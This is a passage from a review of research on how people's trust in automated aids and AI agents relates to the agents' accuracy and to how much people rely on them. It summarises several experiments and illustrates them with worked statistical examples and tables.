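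The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, correct the agent as it worked, or both. The table covers the 63 participants who could do neither, so they all judged the same plans.

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
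| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. Across all participants and tasks, the correlation between plan quality and trust in the plan was only 0.06, which was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Plan quality was more strongly correlated with the accuracy of the result, at 0.40. Trust in the plan was more closely related to how risky people thought the task was than to plan quality, with a correlation of −0.29.

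He and colleagues also report how often trust was "calibrated", meaning that participants trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. This share was 3 to 27% for flawed plans and 75 to 97% for correct ones, depending on the task and on how much control participants had. A gap like this could arise even if participants couldn't tell correct plans from flawed ones. Someone who trusted 87% of plans at random would score 87% on the correct plans and 13% on the flawed ones.

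It is less clear that participants were wrong to trust the flawed plans. The researchers asked them about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. For the credit card bill, the plan was flawed, but the result was still correct 78% of the time, so most people who trusted it got what they expected. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Still, trust doesn't match the results much better than it matches the plans, since it ranged only from 79 to 94% while success ranged from 0 to 98%.

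Trust followed quality more closely once participants had seen the plan carried out. The correlation between plan quality and trust in the execution was 0.26. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always left one out. Of the 63 participants without any control, 89% had trusted this plan, but only 52% trusted the execution. Many participants still missed less obvious failures. In the trip task, about 60% or more of those who got a wrong itinerary trusted it.

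Being able to edit the agent's plans did not make participants' trust better calibrated, although 104 of the 121 who could edit did so at least once. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse. To find a flaw, participants had to compare the plan with the request in detail and understand what the agent could do in a single step. The tutorial had explained the limit on each step, but a step with two transactions may still look sensible to a reader.

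Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire at the end. Their overall trust in the agent correlated at 0.70 with their general tendency to trust automation. Both scores came from that questionnaire, which probably inflates the correlation. Even so, a single trust score at the end of a session may reflect the person more than the agent.

### Advice that gets worse

An agent's performance can also change while someone is using it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to classify images with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first 72 trials. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24 trials, then returned to 90% for the last 72. Participants rated their trust and distrust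 five times, on separate seven-point scales.

The study's results, discussion and conclusion sections all report that trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Peters (2025) that includes the study, reports the same. Peters also describes a fall in trust in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from TRR 318, the research programme behind the study. But the paper's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, which is why the study has a reputation as a contrary result. A conference summary by Peters, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI*, agrees with the abstract.

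The published statistics don't establish whether trust rose or fell after the bad phase. The coefficient comparing trust just after that phase with the two earlier ratings is positive (0.17), which should mean a rise, given the weights printed in the paper. But the paper interprets all these comparisons in the opposite direction, including those for how much participants said they used the advice. A mistake in the signs of the printed weights would explain this, so a fall in trust is more likely. A reanalysis of the public data could confirm it. In either direction, trust changed by well under one point on the seven-point scale.

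Peters and Scharlau found no clear change in trust after the advice's accuracy dropped to 75%. They found a clear fall only after the two blocks with even lower accuracy, and trust did not recover when the advice improved. They relate this to earlier findings that people lose trust more easily than they regain it.

The late reaction makes sense because wrong advice was hard to recognise. Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for the practice rounds and did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad. Without feedback, a participant's main clue that advice is wrong is that it disagrees with their own judgment. Participants' average score without advice corresponds to about 68% correct answers for someone who does not favour either category. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it at the following rates.

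| Accuracy of the advice | Wrong advice in 24 trials | Expected disagreements in 24 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 11.1 |
| 45% | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The first drop in accuracy more than doubled the number of errors but added only about one disagreement in 24 trials, which few people would notice. When accuracy was lowest, errors were more than five times as common as at the start, but disagreements had risen by less than half.

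The researchers also told half of the participants to be sceptical and to decide for themselves when to rely on the advice, but this had no clear effect on trust ratings. As in the Tetris study, what people heard beforehand seems to have mattered little once they had used the agent. However, both groups also heard that the AI generally performed well.

### Ratings that depend on the user's own results

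Users see their own results, which can influence how they rate the agent. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people searched simulated locations with a robot. The robot entered each location first and recommended whether the person should put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous location without the gear died in the simulation, so the robot's worst mistake, advising against gear in a dangerous location, was obvious to those who followed the advice.

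The robot's right and wrong recommendations followed a fixed script, so any difference in results between two people with the same version of the robot came from their own decisions. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. The benevolence items included "The robot looks out for what is important to me."

People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers adjusted for the version of the robot and for how often each person followed its advice. When the share of correct decisions was ten percentage points higher, the benevolence rating was about 0.3 points higher in the first experiment and 0.45 points higher in the second. The evidence was weaker for ability, the rating closest to performance. The first experiment had too few complete answers to test it usefully. In the second, people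 who made better decisions gave higher ability ratings, but adding their decisions to the model did not clearly improve its predictions. Integrity ratings were higher among people who made more correct decisions only in the first experiment.

Gurney and colleagues conclude that people used irrelevant information, perhaps their mood after doing well or badly. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute events to someone's character when the situation caused them.

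A simpler explanation is that people who made fewer correct decisions may have rated the robot lower because it misled them more often. The adjustment does not remove this difference. Suppose a robot gives 20 right and 4 wrong recommendations. One user follows 18 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, and so makes 20 correct decisions. Another follows 17 right and 3 wrong, and makes 18. Both followed 20 recommendations. Among people who follow the same number of the robot's recommendations, those who make fewer correct decisions have always followed more wrong ones.

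The results suggest that users judge an agent by the part of its performance that affected them, and that this affects their view of its intentions more than their view of its ability. This would be an imperfect way to judge the robot, whose advice was the same for everyone, but it would not mean that people ignored performance. In the first experiment, participants whose robot was always right gave more positive ratings than those whose robot was right 80% of the time.

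### Users whose trust changes in different ways

People's trust ratings can change in very different ways over time, even when they see the same mistakes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to check 100 sites for threats with help from an automated detector while doing a tracking task with a joystick. The detector was right in 62 to 70% of cases, depending on the group. After each site, participants learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it.

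The researchers clustered participants by the pattern of their ratings and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as Bayes' rule would suggest, "oscillators" had trust that swung sharply up and down, and "disbelievers" had very low trust. Guo and Yang had earlier found the same three types with automation that was right 70 to 90% of the time. In another study that Chung and Yang describe, Liu and colleagues divided users of a simulated self-driving car into "confident" and "skeptical" groups. The confident users began with more trust, lost it more slowly after a failure, and regained more of it.

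The method sorts everyone into as many groups as the researcher chooses, even if the differences between people are gradual, so it doesn't prove that the named groups are distinct kinds of people. Disbelievers may just be the people at the low end of a continuous range.

Chung and Yang also found that the three types differed on seven of the 28 traits in the survey. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology beforehand, and oscillators tended to be more extraverted. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 28 traits would differ by chance, so some of the seven differences may not appear in a new sample.

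Low trust was sometimes reasonable in this task. The 62% detector raised 44 alarms in 100 trials, and only 8 of them were real threats. The 70% detector raised 60 alarms, of which 40 were real. But when the detectors reported that a site was clear, the 62% detector was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the 70% detector. A user of the 62% detector therefore had good reason to distrust its alarms and trust its all-clear signals. If that user could answer on only one scale, they might give a low rating and look like a disbeliever.

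### Do visible errors explain the disagreement?

These studies disagree partly because the agent's errors were easier to notice in some than in others. Ratings followed performance in the Tetris game and the grid search, where participants could see how well the agent did. The effect was also large in the study by McGrath and colleagues, where participants read plain statements that an agent performed well or badly. Trust barely followed the quality of the language-model agent's plans, in which flaws were easy to miss. The study of those plans is the best test of this explanation, because the same people judged the same tasks twice, and their trust followed quality more closely after they had seen the plan carried out.

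Users who overlook some of an agent's errors overestimate its accuracy and see a smaller gap between good and bad agents. If a user notices a share *v* of the errors, an agent with accuracy *a* appears to have an accuracy of 1 − *v*(1 − *a*). For example, agents that are 90% and 60% accurate appear 98% and 92% accurate to a user who notices one error in five, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 6. Noise in ratings on a seven-point scale could easily hide a difference that small.

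Trust depends on whether users recognise an agent's errors, and they can miss an error even when it is on the screen. Participants in the planning study could see each plan in full and still trusted the flawed ones. Freel et al. (2025) cite conflicting research on how errors affect trust. Some studies suggest that any noticeable error lowers trust by a similar amount, however serious it is, while others find that the effect depends on how easily people detect the error and how they interpret it. On either view, an error that nobody notices should leave trust unchanged.

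The visibility of an agent's errors can't explain why people who see the same errors trust it differently. Chung and Yang's participants learned after every trial whether the detector had been right, yet some still had very low trust, while others' trust swung widely. Better feedback would probably bring average ratings closer to performance, but individual users would still differ.

The studies also differed in how much the agents' performance varied, which weakens the comparison between them. Where errors were easy to see, the differences in performance tended to be large, as with search agents that reported between 20% and 100% of what they found, whereas the flaws in the plans often made no difference to the result. Large differences would affect ratings more even if visibility had no influence. None of these experiments held performance constant and varied only what users could see.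 A direct test could give everyone the same agent and show only half of them which of its answers were wrong.

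## Do people who trust an agent more rely on it more?

People who trust an agent more tend to rely on it only slightly more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was low. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

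### The average correlation

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the results behind an earlier version of the review. Patton found 14 articles with suitable measures, and ten of them supplied 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used an aid or agreed with it. The mean correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Of two people who trust an aid to different degrees, the more trusting one will rely on it more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

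The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight of them were negative. Small samples explain part of this spread. The 0.71 came from six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. The largest study, with 360 people, found a correlation of 0.30 for a less automated aid and 0.09 for a more automated one. Correlations can also be modest for newer agents. In a bargaining experiment with AI assistants, the correlation between prior trust and use was about 0.25.

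Trust ratings and reliance have different units, so the finding that trust rises "twice as fast" as reliance needs careful interpretation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe it as a comparison of effect sizes, which are usually in standard deviations. Suppose a better aid raises mean trust from 5 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.25, and mean reliance from 60% to 68%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The effect sizes are then 0.8 for trust and 0.4 for reliance. If each person makes only a few decisions, chance widens the spread of reliance scores and reduces the effect size for reliance. Part of the gap between the two effect sizes may therefore come from noisier measurement of reliance.

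### An aid that gets better or worse

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether trust and reliance change together when an aid's reliability changes. They analysed data from 80 online workers, who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. In each of 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50% in the same way. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. They did not learn whether the aid had been right.

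Trust stayed flat in both groups. Reliance, measured by the switch rate, rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 points per block with the deteriorating one. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (p < .001), though neither trend was significant alone. Over the whole experiment, reliance rose by about 10 points in the first group and fell by about 15 in the second, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

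Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust, but the switch rate, which is how often users give up their answer when the aid disagrees, can rise with an aid's reliability even if users never change how they treat it. When an aid is always right, users disagree with it only when they are wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a user's first answer is right 70% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. When the aid disagrees, she gives up 60% of her wrong answers but only 40% of her right ones. Her switch rate would be 46% with an aid that is right half the time and 60% with a perfect aid, even if she didn't notice that the second aid was better. This 14-point difference is about as large as the changes in the experiment.

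The same team found a different pattern of trust in an earlier experiment with the same kind of images. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave 98 people an aid whose reliability changed over the same range, but they showed its recommendation before the image. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability. Participants' accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they used its advice at least some of the time.

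This does not show that they used the advice more as it improved. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and follows the aid in half of all disagreements would score 60% with the worst version of the aid and 85% with the best, even though they relied on both equally.

In a second experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, 49 people used an aid whose reliability started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, but participants did not make full use of the better advice. Their accuracy fluctuated between 80% and 85% throughout, although they could have answered every question correctly in the last three blocks by following the aid.

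In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, because missing feedback might explain why trust failed to follow reliability in the experiments above. Trust still did not change as the aid got better or worse. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even though its aid ended up no better than chance.

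This result suggests that trust does not always follow performance, even when errors are visible. First impressions seem to have mattered more here. Participants may instead have paid little attention to the trust question, which they had to answer 30 times, and left the slider near its previous position.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

A driver can trust a navigation app and still ignore it because she knows the city well. Lee and Moray argued in the 1990s that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. In the face-matching experiment *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants rated their trust and their self-confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted self-confidence from trust. A user who rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 9 scores −1. One who rates them at 5 and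 3 scores 2 and, by Lee and Moray's argument, should rely on the agent more despite trusting it less.

Patton's own experiments support this idea. In a simulated warehouse and in a task that involved detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Patton also cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's belief in their own ability influenced their use of automation, but their actual accuracy without it did not correlate with use.

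Self-confidence could considerably weaken the link between trust and reliance. Suppose reliance depended only on a person's trust rating minus their self-confidence rating, and both ratings varied equally between people. If the ratings were unrelated, trust would have a correlation of 0.71 with reliance. But people who give high ratings for trust may also give high ratings for self-confidence. If the ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the correlation between trust and reliance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2), which is 0.5 when *ρ* is 0.5.

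Subtracting self-confidence from trust may be too simple, because it implies that one extra point of trust has the same effect at every level of self-confidence. In a tracking-task study by Williams and colleagues, cited by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust predicted reliance better when people's self-confidence was high. One possible reason is that people who feel unable to do a task will use an aid whether or not they trust it, while confident people can choose to do the task themselves.

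### Workload, risk and the cost of checking

A user who trusts an agent moderately may follow it without checking when busy, but check everything when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose the user believes that the agent is right with probability *a*, that a mistake would cost *L*, and that a check would cost *c* and catch any error. Checking is worthwhile if (1 − *a*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If the user believes the agent is right 90% of the time and a mistake would cost $10, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than $1. Two users who trust the agent equally can therefore rely on it to different degrees, because one has more to lose or less time to check.

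Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that the demands of the work predicted how much aviators used automation, but neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in the system they were using did. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials, each with four simulated flight tasks to do at once, and could switch on automation for any task.

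The type of task strongly affected whether aviators delegated it. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to use automation when they reported a higher workload. The study's 17 participants were enough to detect these effects of task and workload, but too few to rule out a weak effect of trust. A good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 would require about 350 people.

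Workload can also change how closely people watch an agent. Patton describes a study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, but also looked at the automated task less. It would have been wrong to take their fewer glances as a sign of greater trust.

People who trust automation more seem to watch it less. Patton found a mean correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring by eye, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, since the mean comes from three correlations in samples of 35 and 6 people. In another experiment, where participants had to click to see extra information before deciding whether to accept an aid's advice, people with more trust looked more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton attributes the difference to the extra effort of clicking and reading compared with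 glancing.

Harder problems can raise or lower reliance, because people need more help with them but the agent may also make more mistakes. In an experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an automated aid. The aid made no errors on the easiest problems, but was wrong on 27% of the medium ones and 41% of the hardest. Students followed its advice on 81% of the easiest problems, 73% of the medium ones and 64% of the hardest. They seem to have responded more to the aid's mistakes than to their own need for help.

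*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied the effect of risk on 40 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and the drivers believed that half of their pay depended on their driving.

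| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance both fell in this study, but the drop in trust did not necessarily cause the drop in reliance. Rain and the threat of losing money give drivers good reason to watch the road even if they trust the car completely. The slight swerves also made the car perform worse, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of risk. Ebinger and colleagues compared averages for the two drives, which cannot show whether the drivers who lost the most trust also took over most often.

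In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Right after the first failure, drivers trusted the car less and watched the road more. Among drivers who had the failures early in the drive, trust then recovered gradually over several ratings, while monitoring returned to its earlier level without a similar delay. Ebinger and colleagues had expected both to recover slowly, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether the two really recover differently. If they do, a driver could go back to watching the road as little as before the failure while still reporting less trust in the car.

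### How noisy measures weaken the correlation

Trust and reliance can appear less related than they are because researchers measure both imperfectly. A measure's consistency is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. Psychologists call this "reliability" too, but it has nothing to do with how often an aid is right. The standard attenuation formula is:

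observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of reliance measure)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have consistencies of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Trust would then seem to explain 10% of the variation in reliance, when it really explains 25%.

A short experiment can easily produce a consistency as low as 0.5. Suppose people's true switch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each person disagrees with the aid only ten times, chance adds about as much variation as the real differences between people, so the consistency is about 0.5. With 100 disagreements each, the consistency would be about 0.9, and the observed correlation would rise from 0.32 to 0.43.

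Noise alone probably does not explain Patton's average correlation of 0.15. With the same consistencies of 0.8 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of only about 0.24. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the product of the two consistencies would have to be 0.09, for example 0.3 for each measure. Some of the experiments may have measured trust and reliance that badly, but it seems unlikely that most did. Self-confidence, workload and risk can reduce the true correlation, and better measurement would not change that.

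Researchers also usually measure trust by asking about the agent in general, but users decide case by case whether to follow it. Averaging reliance over more cases would reduce chance variation, but the general question would still not measure users' judgments about each case.

### Evidence that trust affects reliance

Changing someone's trust might still change their reliance, even if the correlation between the two is low across people. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) tested whether trust helps explain why people rely more on better agents. In the experiment, 32 people supervised a simulated swarm of drones, which recommended whether to collect possible targets. The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and recorded how participants' trust and reliance changed.

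They used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of reliability on reliance into the part that occurs through trust and the part that doesn't. Suppose a ten-point improvement in an aid's reliability raises trust by 0.8 points and reliance by six percentage points. Suppose also that, at the same level of reliability, each extra point of trust is associated with five percentage points more reliance. The indirect effect through trust is then 0.8 × 5, or four percentage points, and the remaining two occur in other ways. For example, users may recognize more of the aid's good answers without trusting it more overall.

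Hussein and colleagues found a significant indirect effect through trust. They analyzed changes within each person, so their result is compatible with a near-zero correlation across people, who differ in many ways besides trust. Patton cites two further studies by Chancey and colleagues with the same result. However, Hussein and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found an indirect effect through trust and others did not. In the blue-and-orange experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust did not change, so it could not explain the effect on average.

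Mediation also does not prove that trust causes reliance. The researchers controlled how reliable the swarm was but did not directly control how much people trusted it, so reliance might have increased trust instead. Patton cites an early argument by Sheridan that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. A stronger test would change people's trust while keeping the agent's performance the same, and count how often they relied on it.

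How much trust affects reliance may also depend on how well people can judge an agent's work. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when an agent is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand it fully. On this view, trust should matter less in a colour-matching task, where people can form their own opinion of every answer, than with an agent that writes thousands of lines of code. But Hoff and Bashir, cited by Patton, suggest that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot tell how much the automation is helping. The correlations in Patton's review come mostly from decision aids and simulated control tasks, so they cannot show which view holds for complex modern agents.

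Trust can affect users even when it has little effect on how much they rely on a system. Patton gives the example of two operators who are so busy that both must use an automated system. The one who distrusts it may feel more stress and keep checking it, which takes attention away from other work. Both would have the same reliance score, but the distrustful operator could do the rest of the job worse.

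## Does reliance grow when a single agent performs better?

People usually rely more on an agent that performs better, but the increase is often smaller than it should be. How much they should rely on the agent depends on their own accuracy as well as the agent's, and on whether they can tell when the agent is likely to be wrong.

### The best level of reliance

Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an agent is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 56 and both wrong on 6. They will disagree on the other 38, and the agent will be right on 24 of those, or 63%.

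| What the person does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the agent | 70 |
| Follows it in a random 63% of disagreements | 76 |
| Always follows it | 80 |

When a person knows only how accurate they and the agent are overall, their final accuracy is *h* + *r*(*a* − *h*), where *h* is the person's accuracy alone, *a* is the agent's accuracy and *r* is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the agent. Increasing *r* raises final accuracy if *a* is higher than *h* and lowers it if *a* is lower. The best level of reliance therefore jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as the agent becomes more accurate than the person. Someone whose reliance rises in proportion to the agent's accuracy will follow poor agents too often and good ones not often enough.

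A person who follows the agent in 63% of disagreements because it is right in 63% of them is using a form of probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* illustrates this with two buttons, one of which gives a reward on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Always pressing the better button earns a reward 70% of the time, but pressing it on 70% of trials and the other on 30% earns a reward only 58% of the time.

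The formula also shows how much accuracy a user loses by relying too little on the agent. A user who follows the agent in half of all disagreements loses only half a percentage point if the agent is one point more accurate than they are, but 10 points if it is 20 points more accurate.

The best policy changes if the user has clues about individual cases. Suppose the same person is sure of half their answers and guesses the rest. They are right on 90% of the answers they are sure of and 50% of the guesses, so their overall accuracy is still 70%. If they keep the answers they are sure of and use an 80% accurate agent for the rest, they will be right 85% of the time, more often than either would be alone. This rule is best for any agent between 50% and 90% accurate, and above 90% the person should always follow the agent. With more than two levels of confidence, the best level of reliance would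 rise in more steps, so relying on an agent gradually more as its accuracy increases can be sensible.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of falling short of this ideal. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, the best rule follows the agent in 25 of the 38 disagreements, or 66%. Someone who followed it in a random 66% of them would have the right level of reliance but would be correct only about 77% of the time, and the whole eight-point shortfall would be discrimination loss.

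Guo and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. A person who always follows the agent that is 80% accurate accepts all of its wrong answers, so their over-reliance is 100% by that definition, even though they could not do better if they know only the overall accuracies.

A later analysis measured reliance in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants did better than either they or the AI could alone, but much worse than if they had made the best choice on each question about whether to follow the AI. They followed it somewhat too often, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

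People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants and an AI disagreed 3,544 times. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Still, they kept their own wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI was right.

### Better and worse versions of an agent

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?* (2024), Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis varied an agent's skill at Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Participants played ten games with advice from a neural network that had received a low, medium or high amount of training. At each turn, they proposed a move, saw the agent's advice and then made their final move.

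Participants relied uncritically on the highly skilled agent and too little on the less skilled ones. Reliance therefore grew with the agent's skill, but people seem to have required too much skill before relying on an agent. Even an agent that is weak overall can find a winning move that the player has missed.

Copying the skilled agent may be the best way to win against a strong opponent. The drawback was that participants' initial improvement quickly stopped. Dunning and colleagues conclude that the agents' value depended partly on whether users could learn from the advice. It made no difference whether the agent recommended particular moves or gave probabilities.

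In a game study at the US Army Research Laboratory, one version of the AI always recommended the best action, while another gave inaccurate advice. MeriTalk reported that two-thirds of people's decisions went against the AI's advice, regardless of how many errors it made. Players who already knew the game well used the AI less. Anyone who did not already play perfectly had reason to agree with the better version more often.

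Pharmer and colleagues summarise research in which people rely more on diagnostic aids that are more reliable, but fall further short of the best level of reliance. People can therefore rely more on an agent and still lose more accuracy by relying on it too little. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time follows a 75% accurate agent in half of their disagreements and a 95% accurate agent in 70% of them. The user's accuracy is then 2.5 points below the first agent's and 7.5 points below the second's.

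Pharmer and colleagues also describe an earlier ship-steering experiment by Wickens and colleagues. An aid gave the right advice 87% of the time, and students followed its advice 71% of the time. Even following it 87% of the time would have been ideal only if the students had rejected exactly the advice that was wrong. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, which agreed with a navigation rule they had learned, but only 63% of its recommendations to turn left. They seem to have judged the advice by the rule more than by the aid's record.

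The shape-sorting experiments by Zhang and colleagues measure reliance differently, by how much a user's accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. Someone who ignores an aid does equally well whether its advice is right or wrong. When students used each aid for a whole session, they were much more accurate when the 82% aid was right than when it was wrong, but the difference for the 50% aid was not statistically significant. The students had apparently learned to use the 82% aid and largely ignore the other.

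When the aids alternated at random, students were still more accurate on difficult shapes with the 82% aid. But reliability had no clear effect once the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately. Students probably did better with the 82% aid because more of its advice was right, not because they gave its advice more weight.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether advice made decisions more efficient. They used the ratio ln *F*₀(*t*) / ln *F*₁(*t*), where *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the shares of answers students had given by time *t* without and with the aid. A ratio above 1 is a gain. For example, if students had given 50% of their answers within 0.7 seconds without the aid and 60% with it, the ratio would be about 1.4. On average, even correct advice from the better aid produced no clear gain. Wrong advice on easy shapes made students less efficient in the first experiment.

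The researchers excluded four of the 36 students in the first experiment for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, which they took as a sign of inattention. But a student who always followed the aid would score zero on those trials, so the exclusion may have removed some of the students who relied on it most.

### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon proposed in 2007 that an aid less than about 70% reliable can be worse than no aid at all. Zhang and colleagues give the range as 70 to 75%. Designers still often use the figure as a reference point, but the reasoning above suggests that no single threshold can apply to everyone. Following an aid that is right 65% of the time helps a user who would be right 55% of the time alone, but harms one who would be right 80% of the time. A 70% threshold would suit users who are about 70% accurate on their own.

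A poor aid does harm only if people follow it or lose time on it. Wickens and Dixon compared such an aid to a concrete life preserver, because people may cling to it even when they would do better alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the 50% aid slowed the students down, but they did not cling to it, and their accuracy was not clearly lower than without an aid.

An average also doesn't show which of the aid's signals are useful. The 62% detector in Chung and Yang's experiment was well below the 70% threshold, but its all-clear signals still deserved trust. The threshold is best treated as a warning that a poor aid can do harm. Designers still need to compare people's results with and without the aid.

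### Why people underuse a confident AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied why people don't make full use of good advice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true. Participants learned the right answer after each statement.

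Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and they would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Although these averages are similar, there were large differences between cases. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

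In a second experiment, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work. The AI alone would again have been right about 73% of the time.

| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

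Showing people the AI's probabilities helped them, but letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident helped more. When the AI decided those cases, showing people its probabilities for the remaining ones made almost no difference.

People could underuse the AI because they think too little of it or too much of themselves. To separate these causes, economists often use a formula based on log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

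final log-odds = *b* × AI's log-odds + *c* × own log-odds

If true and false statements are equally common, and the person's information is independent of the AI's, both weights should be 1. The table shows the weights Agarwal and colleagues report for their participants and for the radiologists in an earlier study. The last column applies these weights when the AI puts the probability at 80% and the person's own information points to 30%.

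| | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own information (*c*) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Online participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

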